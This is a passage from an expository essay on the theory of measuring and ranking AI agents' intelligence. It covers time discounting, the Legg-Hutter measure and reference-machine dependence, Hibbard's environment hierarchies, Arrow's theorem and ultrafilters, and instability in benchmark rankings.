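| 1,600 cycles | 0.498 | 0.500 |

Every further doubling of the horizon reverses the ranking again. Let F(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + …, which is γ times the discounted average. Then F(γ) = γ − F(γ²), and squaring a γ close to 1 roughly halves the horizon, so if F is above one half at one horizon, it is below one half at about twice that horizon. Applying the identity twice gives F(γ) = F(γ⁴) + γ − γ², which is slightly more than F(γ⁴), so a value above one half recurs each time the horizon roughly quadruples. The gap is tiny, but there is no final segment on which the order stays fixed, and hence no ranking.

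### Fixed time on a clock

An examiner might give every agent the same amount of time. Hernández-Orallo imagines students who receive one exercise after another for half an hour.

| Student | Exercises attempted | Points | Points per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Second | 42 | 18 | 0.43 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Fourth | 5,000 | 50 | 0.01 |

Ranking the students by total points gives the opposite order from ranking them by points per exercise. The fourth student is guessing. A formula that combines accuracy with speed doesn't solve the problem, because a fast enough guesser can beat a careful student under any formula that keeps rewarding speed.

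The same difficulty arises when the two agents run at different speeds. If both complete one cycle per second, the explorer overtakes the other agent after 640 seconds. If the explorer works twice as fast, its average reward per cycle overtakes the other agent's after 320 seconds, and its total reward does so after 58 seconds.

An agent that controls its own pace can also exploit the scoring. Suppose each random guess earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so guessing should score zero on average, and the examiner scores the average reward per guess. The agent can guess quickly until it is ahead, then stop. Half the time it stops after one guess with an average of 1, and otherwise it continues until its wins exceed its losses by one. With enough time, this rule gives an expected score of π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, and Hernández-Orallo puts the expected score of the best possible stopping rule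 at about 0.58.

Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to count fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle. If the last action came a tenth of the way through the test, only the first tenth of the actions count, so an agent that makes 100 guesses in the first minute of a ten-minute test and then rests is scored on only its first ten. An agent that stops after a single lucky guess soon has no scored guesses and gets zero. Hernández-Orallo proves that, in environments where random behaviour earns nothing on average, no random agent can keep a positive score in the long run by stopping. Agents can still gain from subtler changes of pace, which he accepts as part of the behaviour under test.

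Hernández-Orallo and Dowe build a version of this score into their "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment to get an estimate that is better the longer the test has run. They wanted it to work for people, animals and programs, even if the examiner doesn't know how fast the subject is. The test starts with a very simple environment and a time limit of one microsecond. When time is up, it records the subject's average reward and moves on to a new environment, which is more complex if the subject did well and simpler if it did badly. The time limit grows by half each round. The final score is the plain average over all the environments so far.

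This design strongly favours the steady agent. Suppose for simplicity that both agents take one second per cycle and that the explorer must spend another 80 cycles exploring each new environment. For about the first 35 rounds, neither agent has time to act, and both score zero. In the next nine or ten rounds, time runs out before the explorer finishes exploring, and the steady agent leads by 0.7 in each. The explorer wins every round longer than about 640 seconds, but never by more than 0.1.

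Because all rounds count equally, the explorer needs more than 80 of these long rounds to catch up. Each round lasts 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the test would have to run for over ten billion years. If the first time limit were 80 seconds instead of a microsecond, the explorer would catch up in less than two months. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let the examiner change the starting limit when the examiner knows something about the subject, so the starting limit is an evaluation parameter much like γ.

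### What it takes for every weighting to agree

All of these proposals require a decision about time. A measurer can instead avoid choosing a weighting by ranking one agent above another only when every reasonable weighting agrees. Suppose a weighting is reasonable as long as it never counts a later reward for more than an earlier one. Geometric and quadratic weights then qualify, as do tests of any fixed length.

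Let *d*ₜ be the first agent's reward minus the second's in cycle *t*, and let *D*ₜ be the running total of these differences. Let the weights be *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, with a finite sum. Each difference *d*ₜ equals *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₋₁, with *D*₀ = 0. Substituting this and collecting the terms in each *D*ₜ, a step called summation by parts, gives

*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*D*₁ + … + (*w*ₙ₋₁ − *w*ₙ)*D*ₙ₋₁ + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ.

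None of the factors multiplying the running totals is negative, so if the first agent's running total is never behind, every term on the right is zero or more. The first agent then wins or ties under every such weighting, and it wins outright if the weights drop just after a cycle in which its running total is ahead.

Conversely, if one agent's running total is behind the other's at some cycle *k*, then an admitted weighting of 1 up to cycle *k* and 0 afterwards favours the other agent. Giving the later cycles very small weights instead of zero doesn't have to change the result.

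The formula also shows why fixed-length tests are enough to determine whether two agents can be ranked. *D*ₜ is the lead in a test that stops at cycle *t*, and any non-increasing weighting is a mixture of such tests. Two agents therefore keep the same order under all these weightings exactly when they keep it at every possible stopping point. The steady agent leads before cycle 640 and the explorer leads after it, so neither ranks above the other under every weighting, but the explorer that needs 80 cycles does rank above the one that needs a million.

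Measurers who use only geometric weights can agree on the ranking of more pairs of agents, as Foster and Mitra found with investment projects. Suppose the first agent's score minus the second's is 1, −3 and 3 in three successive cycles, giving running totals of 1, −2 and 1. A test that stops after two cycles favours the second agent. But with discount factor γ, the first agent's lead is 1 − 3γ + 3γ², which is never below 0.25, so every geometric weighting favours the first agent. If the first weight is 1, the lead under any weighting is 1 − 3(*w*₂ − *w*₃), which is negative only if the weight falls by more than 1/3 between the second and third cycles. Geometric weights fall by γ − γ² between those cycles, which is at most 1/4.

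Weightings that fall by less and less each cycle lie between these two cases. Repeating the summation by parts shows that an agent cannot lose under any of them if the running total of its running totals is never negative. The differences (2, −3, 2) pass this test, although the ordinary running total dips to −1. The differences (1, −3, 3) fail, and the first agent loses by 0.5 under weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.

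In finance, comparisons of this kind are known as time dominance. *Spaces for agreement*, a paper on investments with distant and risky returns, traces the idea to Bøhren and Hansen (1980) and to Ekern's *Time Dominance Efficiency Analysis* (1981). It extends the method to find choices that people would agree on even if they disagree about risk as well as time. One of its motivating cases is climate policy, where arguments about the right discount rate may have hidden actions that both sides could support. The paper also considers "almost" dominance, when one investment narrowly misses the strict standard.

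### Ranking infinite streams without weights

Economists face the same problem when they compare policies that affect an endless series of future generations. Many object to giving later generations less weight, so they have looked for impartial rankings, in which swapping the rewards of any two periods makes no difference. An impartial ranking of agents would not weight rewards by time.

The overtaking criterion, a well-known attempt, ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some point on, its running total never falls behind the other's. The explorer overtakes the steady agent at cycle 640 and stays ahead, so it ranks higher. Unlike the long-run average, the criterion is sensitive, meaning that raising one reward and lowering none always moves a stream up.

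However, it does not rank every pair of agents. Suppose one agent earns rewards of 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another earns 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first agent's lead in total reward alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 forever, so neither agent stays ahead permanently.

A different score cannot fill such gaps. Basu and Mitra proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that no rule assigning each infinite stream a single real number can be both impartial and sensitive, even if every reward is either 0 or 1.

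The proof starts by listing all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number *r* between 0 and 1, the stream X(*r*) has a 1 in every position whose fraction is below *r*, and a 0 elsewhere. Y(*r*) is the same stream with one of its zeros changed to a 1. By sensitivity, Y(*r*) must score higher than X(*r*), which leaves a gap between their scores.

For any larger number *s*, X(*s*) has all the ones in X(*r*) and infinitely many more. Swapping two positions in Y(*r*) can move its extra 1 to a place where X(*s*) also has a 1. Impartiality means the swap doesn't change Y(*r*)'s score, and sensitivity means X(*s*) scores higher. The gap for *r* therefore lies below the gap for *s*, so every real number between 0 and 1 has a separate gap on the number line. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. This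 is impossible because, unlike the real numbers, the fractions can be listed.

A complete order does not have to come from a score, and complete orders that are both impartial and sensitive exist if one accepts the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Zame, in *Can Intergenerational Equity Be Operationalized?* (2007), and Lauwers, in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams Comes at the Cost of a Non-Ramsey Set* (2010), showed that something like this axiom is unavoidable, because any such order could be used to derive a kind of set that nobody can construct explicitly. The order exists in theory, but nobody can write down a rule for deciding which of two arbitrary streams ranks higher.

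Giving up sensitivity makes an explicit rule possible. One such rule ranks streams by the lowest level to which their averages keep returning. It is complete and impartial, but it ties the quick explorer with the one that needs a million cycles. A finite test avoids the conflict because the plain total over a known number of cycles is complete, impartial, sensitive and easy to compute, but someone still has to choose that number.

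## How the choice of environments changes the ranking

People who agree on how to treat time still have to decide how much each environment counts. In the two coin games, Agent Two ranks above Agent One only if the biased game carries more than about 44% of the weight. Legg and Hutter's formal measure replaces this judgement with a rule that assigns a weight to every environment a computer can simulate. Researchers still use the measure as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the Legg-Hutter score as a continuum of intelligence, and argues that exact thresholds for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are therefore unnecessary.

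### Why environments cannot all count equally

No examiner can give infinitely many environments the same weight. If the shared weight were positive, the weights would add up to infinity, and if it were zero, every agent would score zero.

Equal weights are possible when the number of environments is finite, but they can give every agent the same score. Suppose an agent has to guess three binary digits one at a time, seeing each digit after guessing it, and the test gives equal weight to all eight possible sequences. At each step, half of the sequences that match the digits seen so far continue with 0 and half with 1, so every strategy averages 1.5 correct guesses.

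In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard applies the "no free lunch" theorem about optimisation algorithms to intelligence measures. He shows that every agent gets the same score if environments are finite and never return to an earlier state, and all those of the same size count equally. To distinguish between agents, a measure has to give more weight to environments whose past helps predict their future.

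Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, and point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

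### The Legg-Hutter measure

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so the rewards need no separate discounting. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

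A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the measure has to specify one by choosing a reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. This machine must be universal, meaning it can simulate any other computer. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case.

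Legg and Hutter argue that the measure nonetheless puts simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation does better in almost every environment. A version that remembers the last two steps can also learn to alternate between two actions, and a version that plans two steps ahead will give up a small reward now for a larger one next. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the simplest of these learners because it fails at nearly everything except chess, which gets little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe.

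AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, uses the measure's weights as its initial probabilities for which environment it is in, updates them as it learns, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. This guarantees it the maximum score, but no computer could run it.

Simplicity is a disputed basis for the weights. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, but the programs being weighted in this measure are the test questions, and Hibbard suggests that longer programs should arguably count more because they are harder. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports testing decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

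Legg and Hutter answer part of this objection by distinguishing complexity from difficulty. An environment with intricate observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy. Longer programs also cannot keep gaining weight forever, because infinitely many positive weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero. Hibbard infers from this that all but a tiny part of any agent's score comes from a finite number of environments, and that a few lucky early actions there can give a weaker agent a lead that a stronger one cannot make up in harder environments.

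### Changing the reference machine

A one-bit change in program length can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test contains only the two coin games. If their programs are equally long, the games have equal weight and Agent Two leads 0.445 to 0.41. If the fair game's program is one bit shorter, that game has two thirds of the weight and Agent One leads 0.44 to 0.38.

Legg and Hutter's main defence is that Kolmogorov complexity depends only slightly on the reference machine. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for another, so switching machines adds at most the length of the interpreter to any program. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) likewise puts the possible difference at the size of an interpreter. A few extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a long string, but the intelligence measure weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity,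 so seven extra bits divide its weight by 128.

Rankings are therefore very weakly protected against a change of reference machine. If the interpreters between two machines are *a* bits long in one direction and *b* bits long in the other, switching machines can divide an environment's weight by up to 2^*a* or multiply it by up to 2^*b*. One agent is sure to stay ahead of another only if its original score was more than 2^(*a* + *b*) times as high. Even with seven-bit interpreters, its score would have to be over 16,000 times as high. Few leads could be that large, because some simple environments give every agent the same reward. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents.

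Hibbard showed how to build a machine on which a single environment determines the score. On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. Programs that start with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 never finish. A program that starts with eleven zeros runs the ordinary program that follows them, so the machine is still universal. The chosen environment has a weight of one half, and all the others have a combined weight of less than a thousandth.

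Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the same freedom against AIXI. They define an environment based on the first action of the AIXI designed for some reference machine. An agent that starts with that action gets a reward of 0 in every cycle, while an agent that starts with any other action gets 1 in every cycle. Leike and Hutter score agents by a discounted average of their rewards, so these agents score 0 and 1 in this environment.

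One possible environment gives no reward to an agent that opens with the same action as AIXI, and full reward to any other agent, whatever it does afterwards. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and the remaining 1% is divided as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that opens with a different action scores at least 0.99. The new weights have their own version of AIXI, which opens differently and does very well, but the same method produces another set of weights under which that version fails.

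Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, some reference machine brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. For example, a reference machine could put 99% of the weight on an environment that runs a copy of the policy. This environment gives the agent a reward of 1 per cycle while it does exactly what the copy would do, and no reward after the first time it deviates. The policy then scores at least 0.99, even if it always does nothing.

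Leike and Hutter's own proof uses a subtler environment, which behaves normally until the agent departs from a given policy, then gives no reward ever again. An AIXI whose prior makes this environment probable enough will keep following the policy as long as its rewards are tolerable. For example, it can go on predicting only one bit in three correctly, when random guessing would get half right. Such an AIXI can score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine.

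In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), Alexander, Du and colleagues show that almost any measure of this kind is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in a single environment. This environment first selects another at random, with probabilities proportional to the measure's weights, and then behaves like the one selected. An agent's expected reward in it is therefore the weighted average of its expected rewards in all the others. So a score for general intelligence is also a score for performance in one particular environment, and the choice of reference machine determines the probabilities used there.

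### Requiring every environment to agree

A measurer could avoid choosing a machine by ranking one agent above another only if the first does at least as well as the second in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this condition against any other, which means that every policy is Pareto optimal.

The proof makes the earlier argument about agents with different strategies precise. An environment leads both agents to the first point where they choose differently. In every later cycle, it gives a reward of 1 to an agent that made the first agent's choice and 0 to an agent that made any other. The environment only has to store a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the agents are not. It also needs only finitely many states, so many narrower classes of environments have the same problem.

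If two agents act differently at some point, one environment can reward the first agent's choice and another can reward the second's. Hibbard's construction can give either environment enough weight to decide the comparison, so the choice of reference machine determines which agent ranks higher. Fixing one machine gives a complete order, but requiring all machines to agree leaves every such pair unranked, including AIXI and an agent that always presses the same button.

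### Which machines and environments are reasonable

These results rely on reference machines that hardly anyone would choose. Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by its number of states and symbols. They expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and say it did not much affect the order of their simple learners either.

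Leike and Hutter consider a related rule, which admits a machine only if it and some trusted machine can each run the other with a short interpreter. They object that this only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a trusted machine. The rule would also admit some bad machines, including the one that defeats AIXI. That machine only has to put seven bits in front of each old program to leave the old programs with just under 1% of the weight. Its special environment is simple too. If there are two possible actions, there are only two such environments, and AIXI fails in one of them.

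It would be better to find one machine that stands out as natural, which Markus Müller tried to do in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). He imagined a random walk among universal machines, in which a step from one machine to another is more likely if the first can simulate the second with a short program. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the machines it visited most often could be considered natural. But Leike and Hutter report that no stable pattern exists.

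Later work proposes properties that a natural machine should have. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), any class of machines especially suitable for learning from data must not allow arbitrary weights. This condition excludes rigged machines but doesn't determine which of the others to use.

Alexander and colleagues propose symmetry between rewards and punishments. On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, and reversing an agent so that it seeks punishment instead of reward negates its score. They prove that each of these properties implies the other. Symmetry rules out putting nearly all the weight on an environment that punishes one particular first action, because an agent that ignored its rewards could then score well by choosing a different first action. But it still allows that weight to go on a mirrored pair of environments, one opening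 with a small reward and the other with an equal penalty. If an agent reacts differently to the two openings, the pair can punish it for both reactions.

Other proposals use a reference machine chosen for usefulness rather than neutrality. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes a test that uses a large language model as the reference machine. These choices may be sensible, but each assumes something about the kind of world an intelligent agent should be suited to.

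A measurer can also narrow the class of environments. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes two conditions from earlier work. A random agent must average zero reward, and no environment may have a dead end, after which the agent's actions no longer affect its rewards. The second condition excludes the environments that Leike and Hutter used.

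However, the two conditions do not remove the difficulty. Consider an environment with two actions that runs a copy of some agent and gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches the copy's choice and −1 for each that doesn't. It meets both conditions, because a random agent averages zero and any agent can start earning rewards at any time by matching the copy. The original agent always gets the maximum reward, so no agent can outperform it there. Such an environment exists for every computable agent, however unintelligent.

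Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments in which the weighting matters less. In these environments, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and no mistake permanently puts any state out of reach. If the effective horizon keeps growing, an agent like AIXI eventually gets close to the best possible reward, whatever positive weights it starts with. But this result concerns only long-run performance, which doesn't distinguish fast learners from slow ones.

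### Tests on programs and people

In practice, researchers have tested agents on samples of environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated environments as random programs in BF, a simple language with eight commands, to which they added a ninth for randomness. Their method produces short programs more often, so it favours simple environments without having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long and reversed the rewards in half of the rest, so that a random agent would average zero.

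Legg and Veness tested a random agent, one that tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked from worst to best in the order listed, as the two had expected.

In shorter trials, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the other agents kept their order, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The time parameter can therefore reverse rankings in this test too. Changing the number of symbols on the tape that the programs read and write, or the order in which they output observations and rewards, made no qualitative difference. Legg and Veness note that, apart from such variations, they had tried only one reference machine, BF.

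*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the test. The results for the simpler learners closely matched the originals, but those for MC-AIXI differed. Changing the set of available actions had some effect after all. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but dependent on the reference machine and sensitive to its settings.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) also gave people a test of this kind in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They designed a game in which a player moves between cells on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns and leave rewards and penalties behind them. The player has to work out which is which and where they will go next. Twenty students and staff from a university department each played seven versions, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in all. Q-learning played the same versions.

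On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages zero, the people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, though 20 people may have been too few to detect a modest one. The researchers had improved Q-learning's performance by trying 400 combinations of settings to find good ones, but the people could use experience from earlier games.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. They blamed the weighting of environments, which favours very simple patterns and allows little rich interaction. They wanted more weight on building up knowledge and dealing with others. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

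That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on already knowing that the people are more intelligent. Legg and Hutter had left open whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human senses. If their formula defined intelligence, a tie would show that humans were no more intelligent than the algorithm they tied with. The researchers instead took the tie as a reason to change the weights, so they were using the ranking they expected to help choose the measure. Legg and Veness similarly took it as a good sign that the agents finished in the expected order.

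### Scoring by the hardest level passed

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed a measure that does not add up weighted scores. He objected that the Legg-Hutter measure gives more credit for easy environments than for hard ones, and that it counts rewards from the first step, before the agent has had time to learn.

His alternative is a guessing game. In each round the environment produces a 0 or a 1, and the agent tries to predict it. The agent passes if, after some round, it never makes another mistake. Level *m* contains every deterministic environment with at most *m* internal states, and an agent's score is the highest level at which it passes every environment. If two agents have the same score, the one that stops making mistakes sooner ranks higher.

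For every level, Hibbard constructs an agent that passes it. The agent simulates all the environments on that level, predicts with the first one still on its list, and crosses off any that turn out wrong. No agent with finitely many states can pass every level, because a large enough environment can simulate the agent and do the opposite of whatever it predicts.

Level 1 has four environments. One always produces 0, another always produces 1, a third copies the agent's previous guess, and the fourth produces the opposite of that guess. Three simple agents perform as follows.

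| Agent | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies last guess | Opposite of last guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Guesses the last digit it saw | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Alternates between 0 and 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The second agent passes every environment that the first passes and one more, so it dominates the first over these four environments. Hibbard's measure scores all three agents zero because none passes the whole level. An agent that fails once on an easy level also gets no credit for any successes on harder levels.

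The measure has no weights, but someone still has to sort the environments into levels. If the fourth environment were in the first level and the other three were in the second, the alternating agent would score 1 and the agent that repeats the last digit would score 0. Swapping the two levels would reverse the scores.

Counting internal states is a fairly natural way to set the levels. Hibbard also has a version that sets the levels by computing time, for environments without a fixed number of states. It requires a list of increasingly fast-growing functions, and he recommends starting with small ones so that the measure can distinguish weak agents. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* calls this way of comparing growth rates "somewhat arbitrary" and uses other methods to derive different measures.

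Hibbard also assumes that prediction is the essence of intelligence and that environments are deterministic. If level 1 included a fair coin, every agent would score zero, because none would ever stop making mistakes. He suggests that agents could instead pass by predicting correctly in some fraction of rounds between one half and one, though the examiner would then have to choose the fraction.

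## Why combining separate rankings can fail

Adding up scores from different tests requires choosing weights and assuming that the scores can meaningfully be added. Someone who doubts both the weights and the assumption could use only the order in which each test ranks the agents. This treats the tests as voters and the agents as candidates, and places one agent above another if a majority of tests do. But these pairwise results may not form a consistent ranking.

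### A majority cycle

Suppose three agents take three tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A beats B on Tests 1 and 3, B beats C on Tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on Tests 2 and 3. Dominance would leave all three pairs unranked because no one beats anyone else on every test. Majority voting ranks every pair, but it puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle and so not even a partial order. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

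*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a cycle in results from HELM, a framework that scores language models on several criteria. On formal logic questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. If each criterion counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. A search over other sets of three criteria found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

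### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that combines several rankings of three or more candidates into one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) restates the theorem for tests and AI models. Its conditions, stated in terms of agents, are as follows.

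| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings that the tests could produce. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete order. |
| Pareto | If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single test settles every pair that it ranks, whatever the other tests show. |

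No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second.

One proof assumes a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it has a dictator. A set of tests is decisive if the overall ranking puts one agent above another whenever every test in the set does. The set of all tests is decisive by the Pareto condition.

The main step is to show that if two sets of tests are decisive, the tests they share are decisive too. Suppose the shared tests rank the agents A, B, C. The other tests in the first set rank them C, A, B, the other tests in the second set rank them B, C, A, and all remaining tests rank them C, B, A. Every test in the first set puts A above B, and every test in the second puts B above C, so the overall ranking must put A above C. Only the shared tests rank A above C, so by independence they can put A above C overall whenever every other test disagrees. A similar argument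 extends this to every other pair. The first three rankings are the same ones that produced the cycle.

A similar argument shows that however we divide the tests into two groups, one group is decisive. So for each test, either that test alone is decisive or all the others together are. If no test were decisive alone, every set that leaves out just one test would be decisive, and so would the set of tests common to all of them. But that set is empty, and an empty set can't be decisive. Some single test must therefore be decisive alone, which makes it a dictator.

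Averaging scores produces a complete order without a dictator, and it respects unanimity. Arrow's theorem does not rule it out because it violates his independence condition. The order of two agents depends on how far apart their scores are, not only on which is higher. In the table above, C has the highest average, 0.60, against 0.57 for A and 0.53 for B. If the examiner marks Test 1 out of 2 instead of 1, its scores double and A comes first. If the examiner keeps Test 1 out of 1 but marks Test 2 out of 4, B comes first. Neither change affects how any test ranks the agents.

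Averaging scores assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Converting every score to a percentage doesn't guarantee this. Zhang and Hardt point out that a test with widely spread scores can dominate an average, and that the same improvement may be much easier on one test than on another.

### Infinitely many voters

The proof of Arrow's theorem requires the number of tests to be finite. With infinitely many tests, decisive sets can keep shrinking without ever reaching a single test. The economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann worked out the consequences in 1972. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) applied them to the kind of agents Legg and Hutter describe, but only in cases without randomness.

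Alexander arranges environments in an infinite list and uses an ultrafilter to decide which sets of them win. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets that meets four conditions:

- The empty set does not win.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
- The overlap of two winning sets wins.
- For every set, either it or the set of all other environments wins.

Agent A counts as more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more total reward form a winning set. The two tie if the environments where they earn equal total reward form a winning set.

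This comparison is complete because exactly one of three sets wins: the environments where A is ahead, those where B is ahead, and those where they are level. The overlap of winning sets also wins, and the empty set loses, so two of these sets cannot both win, because they don't overlap. All three cannot lose either, because their opposite sets would then all win, and no environment is in all three opposite sets.

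It is also consistent. If A beats B on one winning set of tests and B beats C on another, A beats C on every test the two sets share, and those shared tests also form a winning set. Majority voting can fail because the tests shared by two majorities may not be a majority. In the cycle above, the two tests where A beats B and the two where B beats C have only Test 1 in common.

Some ultrafilters are dictatorships, meaning that one environment determines the whole ranking. Alexander shows that this would be a bad measure of intelligence, because in any single environment without randomness, a program that ignores everything it observes can match any agent's reward by replaying that agent's actions. Free ultrafilters are not dictatorships, and mathematicians have proved that they exist.

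Ranking all agents by their results across infinitely many environments is therefore coherent. Neither majority cycles nor Arrow's theorem rules out a complete order that respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator. But there are many such orders. If each of two agents does better in infinitely many of the listed environments, some free ultrafilters rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. One agent ranks above another under every free ultrafilter only if it does better in all but finitely many environments. When the list includes every computable environment, no agent meets this standard against one that acts differently, much as Leike and Hutter found for dominance.

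The comparison is useless in practice. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide which agent ranks higher, because splitting such a set repeatedly would leave a single deciding environment, which a free ultrafilter rules out. Even a million test results therefore have no effect on the ranking. Nobody can write down a free ultrafilter either, only prove that one exists. The same problem was the obstacle to impartial orders of infinite reward streams. Alexander calls the comparisons "purely theoretical and not useful for doing concrete computations".

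They also prevent an agent that mixes two others from ranking strictly between them. For example, an agent might act like a brilliant agent if its first observation is an even number and like a hopeless one if it is odd. Either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set, so the mixed agent ties with the brilliant agent or with the hopeless one. However someone divides the environments in two, one of the halves has no effect on the ranking, which fits badly with Legg and Hutter's idea of success in a wide range of environments.

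Alexander describes the ultrafilter as a master parameter that conceals many arbitrary choices, including how to discount future rewards and how much risk to accept. On that description, the ultrafilter still contains all the evaluation parameters, and nobody can inspect it.

### Diversity and stability in benchmarks

Many AI benchmarks combine a large number of tests. Some average the scores, while others, including HELM, use the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test. The win rate uses only rankings and always gives a complete order, but it violates independence, because adding or removing one model can change the order of two others.

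Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tests. Four tests rank the models X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. If a model earns one win for each model it outranks on each test, X and Y have 10 wins each and Z has 7, so X and Y tie for first place. (Majority voting would give another cycle, since X beats Y by 6 to 3, Y beats Z by 7 to 2, and Z beats X by 5 to 4.) Adding a fourth model that loses to Y on all nine tests but beats X on three gives Y nine more wins and X only six. Y now leads by 19 to 16, although every test still ranks X and Y in the same order as before.

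Such flips also happen with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was the least accurate model but faster than Claude, moved GPT-3.5 to fourth and Claude to fifth. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects.

To find out how common such instability is, Zhang and Hardt measured the diversity and sensitivity of existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. It is 0 if all tests give the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings look random. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can shift after changes that should be irrelevant.

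For benchmarks that use win rates, the irrelevant change was adding lower-ranked models, and the result measured was whether the top fifth changed order. For benchmarks that average scores, the change was replacing some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones. This moves every model's score on that test towards the level of guessing without changing the models' expected order. It shrinks all the gaps between models on the test by the same proportion, so it affects the overall ranking in the same way as giving the test less weight.

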